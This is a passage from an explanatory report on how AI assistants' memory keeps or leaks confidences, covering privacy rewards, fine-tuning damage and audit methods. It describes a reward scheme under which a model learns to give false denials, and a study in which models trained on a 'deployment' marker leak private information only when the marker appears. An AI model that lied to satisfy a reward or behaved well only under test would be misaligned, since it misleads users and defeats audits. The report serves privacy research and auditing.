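The team trained the reward model without data on omissions because people had marked too few. As a result, the models that learned from it left out more of the information their tasks needed. The judge that read people's comments mostly avoided this problem, although Qwen3 8B still omitted more than it had originally.

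On PrivacyLens, the best training reduced Nemotron's leak rate from 49.3% to 38.3% and made it slightly more helpful. The Qwen3 models leaked only about two percentage points less but became clearly more helpful. GPT-5.5 did much better than any of the small models on the new scenarios, though it was also one of the two judges. These experiments don't show how much the same training would improve a leading commercial model.

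### Training what enters memory

Both methods train the final answer, but a model can also learn what to store, as *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed. For each new piece of information, a memory manager adds an entry, updates one, deletes one or changes nothing. A second model then answers a question from the resulting memory, and the manager receives a reward only if the answer exactly matches the correct one. In one example, a user adopts a dog named Buddy and later another named Scout. An untrained manager treats the second adoption as a contradiction and deletes the entry about Buddy, while the trained one records both dogs. With only 152 training questions, the system clearly outperformed Mem0.

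This reward has no privacy term, so it could train a manager to break confidences. If one of the questions were "Who may leave this quarter?", the manager would earn the reward only by storing Jonas's plans. *CMI-Mem* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for relevant information that memory does not yet contain, which would also favour storing his remark.

*DeltaMem* (2026) scores the contents of the memory directly. This suits confidences better, because a designer could leave Jonas's remark out of the target memory and reward the memory manager for matching that target. But the paper presents the method as a way to make memory more accurate, not more private. *All-in-One Memory* (2026), which also trains a memory agent, leaves safeguards for consent, retention and deletion to whoever deploys it.

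*MemPrivacy* (2026) may be the nearest step towards a privacy reward. It uses reinforcement learning to improve a model that runs on the user's device and finds private passages, which the system replaces with labelled placeholders before anything reaches memory in the cloud. This trains the model to detect private text, but not to decide whether to store it. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) treats writing, storing, retrieving and using memories as a single privacy problem, and notes that existing memory tests rarely separate appropriate personalisation from unnecessary use of private details.

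A reward for confidences could replay the later conversations in which a stored memory would matter:

R = C − u × P − v × S

C is 1 if Maya gets a correct answer when she plans alone, P is 1 if Priya learns the secret in the channel, and S is 1 if the manager stored something that the speaker asked it not to keep. The weights u and v set the penalties. Training has to measure S by inspecting the memory, because a forbidden entry might never appear in an answer. If Jonas asked for no record, training should drop C for questions about his plans, or the manager would be penalized whatever it did.

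### Written principles and their reasons

Developers can also train a model on written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to such principles, then learns from the revisions. Anthropic trains Claude using a constitution whose current version mostly explains its reasons instead of listing rules. The hope is that a model that has learned why confidences matter will handle cases no rule describes, such as a colleague who says "this is just between us" about an office move.

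There is little published evidence that this works for confidences. The most relevant comes from *It Takes Two*, which used the scenarios from Lan and colleagues. The model first wrote an explanation of why each fact was suitable or unsuitable to share. Two copies of the model then served as teachers, one reading the reasons for sharing and the other the reasons for withholding. The model in training saw neither set of reasons and learned to match both teachers by minimising:

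λ × KL(π ‖ π_share) + (1 − λ) × KL(π ‖ π_withhold)

KL measures how much the trained model's word probabilities, π, differ from a teacher's, and λ sets the balance between the teachers. With λ at 0.5, the share of answers from Qwen3 4B that included everything required and nothing restricted rose from 26.0% to 57.3%. When the teachers got bare lists of permitted and forbidden facts instead of reasons, the share rose to 45.2%, mainly because the answers left out more of what the task needed. In a version of the model that does not reason at length, giving the teachers reasons instead of lists raised the share by only 3.8 points, and the lists were slightly better at preventing disclosure.

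The training also helped when the model used the same memories for many tasks. On the *CIMemories* benchmark, the violation rate stayed below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the original model and 21% with the keyword reward.

These results suggest that reasons help a small model learn which facts to keep confidential. They do not show that a general document about good conduct would have the same effect, because the model was explaining decisions that GPT-4 had already made about individual facts. The study examined only final answers, so a confidence could still leak through a tool call or memory update.

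### How harmless training can damage privacy

Companies often adapt a finished model to their own work by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning can make a model worse at handling private information even when the examples contain no privacy violations.

Researchers wrote 3,000 office requests, each with two equally useful responses. In one, the assistant asked before looking through emails or files. In the other, it used whatever it judged relevant without asking. They fine-tuned six models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 8B. Models that learned to act without asking lost an average of 70.2% of their accuracy on PrivacyLens, and GPT-4o mini lost 98.1%. On CIMemories, the average loss was 15%. Models trained to ask first lost less than 1.5%.

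Several ordinary datasets also caused damage. The table shows the fall in PrivacyLens accuracy relative to each original model.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic conversations | 24.3% | 20.4% |
| The same conversations with users' demographic details added | 33.3% | 22.1% |
| Customer support | 17.1% | 18.9% |
| Code that prints its internal variables for debugging | 20.2% | 18.8% |

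Fine-tuning on school maths problems caused almost no loss, so fine-tuning is not harmful in itself. Goel and colleagues suggest that the damaging examples all teach the model that it may use anything it can access. Even the debugging code fits this explanation, since it routinely displays values that would otherwise stay hidden.

Standard tests missed the problem. After the models were trained on empathetic or customer support conversations, their scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, changed by at most 2%, and their scores on a test of everyday knowledge stayed the same or improved. A company that fine-tuned Maya's assistant on old support chats could run both tests, find nothing wrong and still have an assistant that is worse at keeping Jonas's secret.

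Removing the 10% of empathetic conversations that seemed most harmful, according to the model's internal activity, reduced GPT-4o mini's loss from 24.3% to 14.9%. These were mostly exchanges where someone described their feelings at length and the assistant encouraged them. For the office requests, replacing half the examples with ones where the assistant asked first reduced GPT-4o mini's loss from 98.1% to 65%. The models are old, and the experiments covered only training on example responses, so current models may be less affected. But the results are a good reason to repeat privacy tests after every round of fine-tuning.

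### A worked reward for Priya's question

Suppose the model has read Jonas's remark when Priya asks who might leave. A reward could score its reply as:

R = 1 − w_L × L − w_O × O − w_F × F

L is 1 if the reply leaks the secret, O is the share of the question it leaves unanswered, and F is 1 if it says something false. The weights set the size of each penalty. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Reply | L | O | F |
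|---|---|---|---|
| "Jonas may resign." | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Nobody, as far as I know." | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The standing reply ("I don't answer questions about who might leave...") | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The standing reply gets 0.6 for omission because it doesn't name anyone but does tell Priya whom to ask. The false reply gets 0 because it looks like a complete answer. The next table gives the rewards under four sets of weights.

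| w_L, w_O, w_F | Names Jonas | False denial | Standing reply | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 | Tie between the denial and the standing reply |
| 3, 1, 0 | −2 | 1 | 0.4 | False denial |
| 0.5, 1, 3 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.4 | Names Jonas |
| 3, 1, 3 | −2 | −2 | 0.4 | Standing reply |

In the second row, the designer penalises both leaks and unhelpfulness, which seems sensible, but the model learns to lie. The standing reply scores best only if 0.6 × w_O is smaller than both w_L and w_F.

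Real training may be less sensitive to such changes. The dissertation tested five pairs of weights for required and restricted keywords. Moving from the most permissive pair to the strictest lowered Qwen2.5 7B's leak rate on PrivacyLens only from 38.5% to 32.3%, and its helpfulness from 2.12 to 2.01 out of 3.

Even the weights in the last row are not enough if the reward is computed separately for each case. In a quarter when nobody has confided anything, "Nobody, as far as I know" is true and earns 1, while the standing reply still earns 0.4. The model would therefore learn to refuse only when it has a secret, and Priya could read each refusal as a yes.

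To prevent this, a designer can train on pairs of cases that are identical except for the secret, and subtract 1 if the replies differ. Refusing only when there is a secret then earns 0.4 + 1 − 1 = 0.4 for the pair. Giving the standing reply both times earns 0.8, and denying both times earns −1. *It Takes Two* similarly defines ideal behaviour as completing the task with each reply equally likely whether or not the model sees the forbidden information. But a model that always said "nobody" would also reply the same way in both cases, so the reward still needs its penalty for false statements.

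### Whose judgements the model learns

In the keyword method, GPT-4 labeled what was private, and a model's labels can be strange. When Tamber and colleagues had GPT-5.5 recreate the unpublished labels for *CIMemories*, it marked one employee's record of no absences "since becoming sober" as something to tell a performance review committee. A model trained on that label would learn to tell an employer about an employee's recovery from addiction.

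Human judgements avoid some of these mistakes, but people disagree too. In *PrivacyAlign*, pairs of annotators agreed 78.4% of the time on whether a reply leaked information. On omissions, their agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.12), partly because they saw only the two replies and not everything the assistant had read. The annotators came from more than 20 countries, but all were fluent in English. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that combining the annotators' preferences into one reward can erase legitimate differences. *Reinforcing privacy reasoning in LLMs via normative simulacra from fiction* proposes norms extracted from novels as another source, which would cover more settings but also bring in the novelists' assumptions.

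Another difficulty is that *PrivacyAlign* aims to match what users want. In Jonas's case the user is Maya, and someone judging replies on her behalf might accept a disclosure that Jonas would not. Developers could ask some judges to take the position of the person being discussed. If a speaker has stated a condition, the label should follow it without a vote. The examples should include harmless facts told in confidence and health details shared openly, so that the model learns to follow the condition rather than the topic.

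### Behaving well only when a case looks like a test

A model might keep confidences only in situations that resemble its training. The prompts that Lan and colleagues used in training list the available facts line by line and include a warning that it is critical not to share inappropriate data. Maya's request for a staffing update would contain no such warning. The gains on PrivacyLens, whose cases are longer and less tidy, suggest that the models learned more than the format. Tamber and colleagues trained with an ordinary prompt, which makes it harder for a model to associate discretion with a warning.

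Goel and colleagues trained models to use information freely when a request began with a marker containing the word "deployment", and to ask first when it didn't. The models protected private information on ordinary requests but leaked more when the marker was present, so a test without the marker would have missed the problem. The team trained the models to behave this way deliberately, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would have the same effect.

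Developers can make such a switch less likely by placing confidences in the middle of long, dull tasks, varying the format and removing any mention of privacy. They should also include many cases in which sharing is right, so that a model loses reward if it becomes cautious whenever it detects a test. Training will still differ somewhat from real use because, as Tamber and colleagues point out, collecting people's real private conversations for training would violate their privacy.

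## Auditing whether confidences are kept

Training can fail in ways that standard tests miss, so somebody has to check the finished assistant. An auditor of Maya's assistant must judge the whole system, including its stored memory, its search, and the model that writes the answers.

### The order of work

The auditor should first write down the norm being tested, because "keeps confidences" is too vague to test. If someone asks the assistant not to repeat a remark, the norm could be that the assistant may use it only in front of people who were on the call. If someone asks the assistant not to keep a remark, the norm could be that its memory contains nothing about the remark after the call. The auditor should also set the pass mark before seeing any results.

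The next step is to plant canaries, which are invented secrets that prove a leak if they appear later. In a test account, someone playing Jonas says off the record that he has an offer from Quellmark Optics, a fictional company. If that name turns up in an answer to Priya, it can only have come from the call. In a matching account, Jonas announces the same offer to the whole channel, so the assistant should be free to mention it. Comparing the two accounts shows whether the assistant follows the speaker's condition or just avoids the topic.

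The canary should be a small part of a long, ordinary conversation, with other sessions before and after it. In MemJoin, the test of secrets assembled from harmless entries, Yang and colleagues dated the sessions three or four weeks apart and the final task seven weeks after the last session. When a model reworded the dialogue, they barred it from using words such as "private" and "confidential", which could have alerted the system being tested. An auditor should leave out such words in some cases and have the speaker say "off the record" in others.

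Some of the later questions should make a leak more likely. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on invented office tasks. All nine disclosed sensitive information more often when writing to a superior than to a subordinate. Pressing for a thorough message also increased leaks. Priya should therefore ask her question several times, once adding that she needs the full picture.

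Finally, the auditor separately checks what the system stored, what it gave the model and what the assistant said. The last check covers drafts, notifications and web searches as well as answers. The table shows how the verdict on Priya's question depends on the norm.

| In memory | Given to the model | In the answer | "Do not keep it" | "Do not repeat it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Pass | No breach, but Maya has lost a memory she could have used |
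| Yes | No | No | Fail | Pass |
| Yes | Yes | No | Fail | Fails the audience rule, though Priya has learned nothing yet |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fail | Fail |
| None found | None found | Yes | Fail | Fail, and the auditor has missed a copy |

### Why a clean answer is not enough

An assistant may pass an audit only because its search didn't retrieve the secret that time. In MemJoin, each memory system normally gave the model at most five entries. When Yang and colleagues gave the model everything in the store, disclosure rose with all six systems. With SimpleMem, it rose from 9.4% to 17.7% of cases. A new search setting or a differently worded question could have a similar effect in a real product.

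Auditors can also make the opposite mistake of passing an assistant that keeps confidences only because it is useless. An assistant that refuses every request or stores nothing never leaks. When Yang and colleagues gave the model no history, it disclosed no secrets, but it fully or partly declined 53% of the requests.

Counting completed tasks exposes an assistant that refuses everything, but it can miss one that remembers nothing. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *MemAudit* that an agent with no memory completed 99.9% of its tasks, as many as agents with memory. The auditor therefore needs questions that only memory can answer. Some should ask about ordinary facts from the same calls, and others should come from Maya alone, who is allowed to use what Jonas told her. It also helps to rerun each conversation without the off-the-record request, much as BEMULA did with requests to forget.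 If the canary is missing from both runs, its absence doesn't show that the request had any effect.

A reasonable pass mark might be that no canary reaches the wrong people and Maya still recalls at least 90% of the ordinary facts.

### The context snapshot

The check on what the model received needs a record of the exact text sent to it. Liu captures this text at the moment the system sends the request, so the auditor does not have to rely on a reconstruction. Each item is linked to its source and its audience, and a separate trace records why the system admitted it. For Priya's question, the snapshot might contain these items:

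| Item | Source | Audience | Allowed in the channel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The launch is on 12 March" | Shared channel, 3 February | Everyone in the channel | Yes |
| "Refer questions about departures to managers" | Company setting | Public | Yes |
| "Jonas has an offer from Quellmark" | Call, 9 February | Maya, Jonas | No |

The third item is a failure even if the assistant gives a perfect reply. A program can find it by comparing lists of names, so nobody has to judge whether the reply contained a hint. The check does not need a model. Liu ran the retrieval software without one and got the same result, with no forbidden fact in any of the 79 scenarios.

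An item with no recorded source or audience should also count as a failure. Liu found this problem in summaries of a person or thing that combine facts from several conversations without tracking each one. The system withholds those summaries from everyone except the assistant's owner.

A snapshot is reliable only if its labels are correct. If the system wrongly recorded that Priya was on the call, the snapshot will not reveal a breach. In a test account, the auditor knows who attended and can check the labels against that. The snapshot also cannot show what the model inferred from items it was allowed to read, so the auditor still has to read the answers.

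### Recovering secrets from stored memory

Searching memory for the word "Quellmark" will miss an entry such as "Jonas is considering a job at an optics company". *MemAudit*, which Ma and colleagues first released as MEMPROBE, more thoroughly tests how much someone could learn about a user from the memory an agent leaves behind.

The benchmark has 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden facts (1,550 in all) about their skills, knowledge, past events, view of themselves and preferences for how an assistant should help. Each user asks for help with 31 tasks that give the facts a chance to come up without naming them. A separate model that sees only the task rejects it if the hidden fact can be guessed from the wording. Afterwards, one model reads the agent's memory and tries to reconstruct each fact, and another scores the attempt from 0 to 1. They do this once with the whole memory and once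 with only the five entries the system's own search returns.

| Memory system | Score from the whole store | Score from five entries | Past events only, from five entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Every message, word for word | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Mem0 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Mem-T | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.23 |

Ma and colleagues treat a high score as good because they want memory to be useful. An auditor should want a high score for ordinary facts but zero for anything a speaker asked the system not to keep. Auditors should not test through the search box, because the gap between the first two columns shows that they would miss secrets still in the store. With the first three systems, this gap is wider for past events than for preferences about how the assistant should help, and a remark made once on a call is more like a past event than a standing preference.

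An auditor can mistake a failed reconstruction for privacy. Mem-T scored 0.13 because its store was too large for the model that had to read it, so most of the reconstruction failed even though the information was still there. Auditors can avoid this error by reading a large store in parts and confirming that their method can find ordinary facts known to be in it.

The simulated users spoke freely, so they may never have mentioned some of the facts. People checked a sample of 30 cases blamed on memory and confirmed in only 22 that the user had disclosed the fact. An auditor can avoid this uncertainty by scripting the sentence that contains the canary.

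### How many clean trials are enough

If an assistant leaks with probability p each time it answers, the chance of at least one leak in n independent answers is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5%, the chance is about 23% over five answers and 51% over fourteen. Priya could ask that many questions in a month.

The auditor has to reason in the other direction, from clean trials to the leak rate. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no leak in n trials would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

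p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Clean trials | Leak rate could still be as high as | Chance of a leak in 100 answers at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Over 99% |
| 79 | 3.7% | 98% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

An auditor needs about 3,000 trials with no leaks to show that the leak rate is below 0.1%. If one leak occurs, supporting the same claim takes about 4,700 trials in total, and the auditor should decide in advance whether to allow the extra trials.

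Different methods give slightly different limits. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) reports 95% Wilson intervals. Because these allow for error at both ends, they would put the upper limit for 79 clean trials at 4.6%.

These calculations assume independent trials, but answers about the same conversation are not independent, because a system that stored the secret badly once may fail on all of them. A common correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per conversation and ρ is the correlation between them. If an auditor asks 60 questions about each of 50 conversations and ρ is 0.2, the 3,000 answers provide about as much information as 234 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 1.3%. Yang and colleagues treat the case, not the answer, as the unit of analysis for this reason. Auditors would get better evidence for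 the same effort by using more conversations and asking fewer questions about each.

The limits also apply only to the kind of question in the test, not to a colleague who keeps rephrasing a question until the assistant reveals a confidence. Tests such as *PrivacyAlign*, whose cases were chosen because models had already failed them, cannot be used to estimate how often leaks happen in ordinary use.

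The calculation is unsuited to a fixed rule. Liu's audience rule excludes forbidden items by construction, so the 79 clean scenarios test whether the software implements the rule. They do not mean that the rule fails up to 3.7% of the time. A bug in one part of the software would probably cause a failure every time that part ran, but a scenario that never runs that part would not reveal the bug even if repeated 3,000 times. The auditor should list every route by which memory can reach the model and test each one, including unusual cases such as a missing attendance list. Liu checked three kinds of store (recent messages, long-term summaries and a graph of linked facts), and each applied the rule at a different point.

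### Who writes the answer key

When a tester shares a canary (a fact planted to detect leaks) and says it is "off the record," the assistant is clearly expected to withhold it. If the speaker sets no condition, someone has to decide what the assistant should have withheld.

Models write most answer keys because they are cheap, and people often agree with their labels. In *CI-Work*, a model sorted facts into those a task needed and those that were inappropriate to share. Three employees with privacy training then judged 200 of these facts without seeing the labels. They agreed with the model (on 95.0%, 91.5% and 82.5% of the facts) about as often as they agreed with one another (81.0% to 88.5%). However, the sorting process had rewritten any fact the model found ambiguous, so these were fairly clear cases.

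*PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that serve several people, reports similar agreement, with its labels matching the majority of a human panel on 86.5% of 599 facts. Most disagreements arose because people accepted uses of information that had more cautious labels in the benchmark, so an assistant could lose marks for behaviour that most people would allow.

A panel's disagreements are useful information too. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (2025) asked five raters which action was right in each case. In one part of the test, they were unanimous on 68% of the cases and split four to one on the rest, and the paper reports results for the two groups separately. An auditor could base the verdict on the unanimous cases and report the contested ones without a pass mark.

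None of these panels included the person whose secret was at stake. An auditor could recruit pairs of people to hold the test conversations, give one person in each pair an invented secret to confide, and afterwards ask that person who should be allowed to know it. This costs more than using a panel and may produce stricter answers. But it comes closest to asking Jonas, whereas a panel of managers might side with Priya.

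### When an AI judges the answers

Reading 3,000 answers by hand is tedious, so auditors use language models as judges. To check for a canary such as the name "Quellmark", they should first run an exact text search, which never misses the name in plain text. A judge can then look for paraphrases. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* uses both methods in this order, with a person reviewing the conversation when they disagree.

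AI judges tend to miss leaks. In *CI-Work*, the AI judge agreed with the majority of three people 88% of the time. In 38 of its 43 errors, the judge missed a sensitive fact that people saw in the output, and the other 5 were false alarms. Fu and colleagues therefore describe their leak rates as a lower bound. The missed cases were about a tenth of all judgements, including those where nothing leaked, so the judge must have missed a larger share of the actual leaks.

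Finding no leaks is weaker evidence if the judge misses some. If a judge catches a share s of leaks, the auditor needs about 3/(s × p) trials with no flagged leaks to show that the leak rate is below p. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 4,300 trials with a judge that catches 70% of leaks, compared with 3,000 for one that catches them all. To estimate s, the auditor can mix in answers known to contain leaks, including subtle ones. A person should also read every answer the judge flags and a random sample of the rest.

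Agreement between AI judges is weaker evidence that their answers are correct than it looks. Yang and colleagues used three AI judges and report that at least two agreed on every yes-or-no question, which is guaranteed with three judges and two possible answers. On the five-level disclosure scale, at least two agreed 99.1% of the time, which is more informative but could still reflect shared mistakes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that people have not yet systematically checked the judges' answers.

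Tamber and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how well AI judges agreed with each other and with the research team's own careful labels. Pairs of judges agreed on leaks with an average kappa of 0.47, which rose to 0.71 when the judges could also read what people had written about two other replies to the same task. Agreement with the team's labels was lower, averaging 0.45 without human comments and 0.54 with comments on one other reply, against 0.62 for the majority of ordinary annotators. The comparison with the team's labels covers only 60 replies, but it suggests that human comments improve judges' agreement with each other more than their accuracy.

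People who check a judge should not know its verdict. For *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, two research assistants independently labelled each item without seeing the model's output or knowing which version of the system had produced it.

### Audit logs that keep the secret

A context snapshot of Jonas's remark is another copy of it. If the company keeps every snapshot for a year, the audit log becomes the most complete record of what its staff said in confidence, and a court could order the company to produce it. The table compares four ways to reduce this risk.

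| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | What a stolen copy reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic accounts | All three checks, in full | Different treatment of real accounts | Invented secrets |
| Labels without content | Whether each item given to the model was allowed there | Wrong labels, and hints in the answers | Possibly who confided in whom |
| Full text kept for a few days | Almost anything, while it lasts | Leaks that someone reports later | Everything from those days |
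| Checks on the user's device | Whether a real secret appeared in an answer | Copies on the provider's servers | Only the results |

Labels in an audit log can reveal a secret even if the log omits its content. A reader who sees "audience: Maya and Jonas; withheld from Priya; topic: departures" can infer nearly all of it. The log should therefore replace names with codes that change often, and record only the items that the system gave the model. Since this log omits withheld items, the auditor can use synthetic accounts to measure whether the system withholds too much.

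Some systems replace a record's text with a digest, a short code computed from the text, so that an auditor can later confirm that the record hasn't changed. Liu uses digests this way for synthetic and redacted records. An ordinary digest is risky for real confidences, because someone who suspects that Jonas may resign could compute the digest of "Jonas may resign" and look for a match. Adding a key to the computation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

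On-device checks expose the least of users' conversations, but the auditor has to trust that the device ran the right program, and a count of failures doesn't explain why they happened. Keeping conversations for a short time makes failures easier to investigate, but a legal order can extend that time, as happened to OpenAI in 2025.

Auditors can best judge whether confidences are kept by using synthetic accounts, where they can read everything without exposing anyone. Labels from real traffic can then confirm that the assistant follows the same rule with real users. The company should keep full text only when a check fails, and only long enough to find the cause.

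### What outsiders can inspect today

An outside auditor can see what an assistant says and part of what it stores. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* used real ChatGPT memories from eighty users, who requested copies of their data from OpenAI under Article 15 of the GDPR and donated them, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Studie*. An auditor in Europe could make the same request for a test account. But an export of stored memories doesn't show which ones the system gave the model for a particular answer, so the auditor needs the provider's help to check retrieval. Even Liu has kept the evidence from runs with a real model private.

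Data protection authorities have stronger powers, since the GDPR lets them demand the information they need from a company and inspect its equipment. Their recent actions on chatbots have mostly concerned training. On 17 November 2026, Belgium's Autorité de protection des données reprimanded the company behind a chatbot-building app, according to *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*. The authority accepted that the company could train on ordinary conversations, but found that training on sensitive ones, such as those about health, required explicit consent that the company did not have. The company has four months to comply before it faces penalties of up to €2,000 a day, and it can appeal.

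Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the large technology companies in the EU. On 4 December 2026, it announced that several companies had planned to train models on private messages accessed through AI agents but had committed not to. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) also raises Jonas's problem, that people who write to someone with an AI agent probably don't know it may read their messages. The commission says it will check that the companies keep their commitments.

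In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots work, including how they use personal information from conversations. The orders were part of a study, not an enforcement action. None of these authorities reported testing whether a chatbot's memory retains what people say in confidence.

The Council of Europe, a 46-member body separate from the EU, has drafted guidelines on privacy in AI systems. Rijo (2026), in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*, describes the August 2026 version, which was due for adoption that November. The draft recommends that organisations keep an inventory of every model, tool, memory store and data flow in an agent system. It warns that memory functions may retain conversations indefinitely, and that a system may process personal data in intermediate steps even when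 none appears in the input or final output. The guidelines only interpret an existing treaty and create no new duties. Still, an auditor would first ask for an inventory of memory stores, because they can't search a store they don't know exists.
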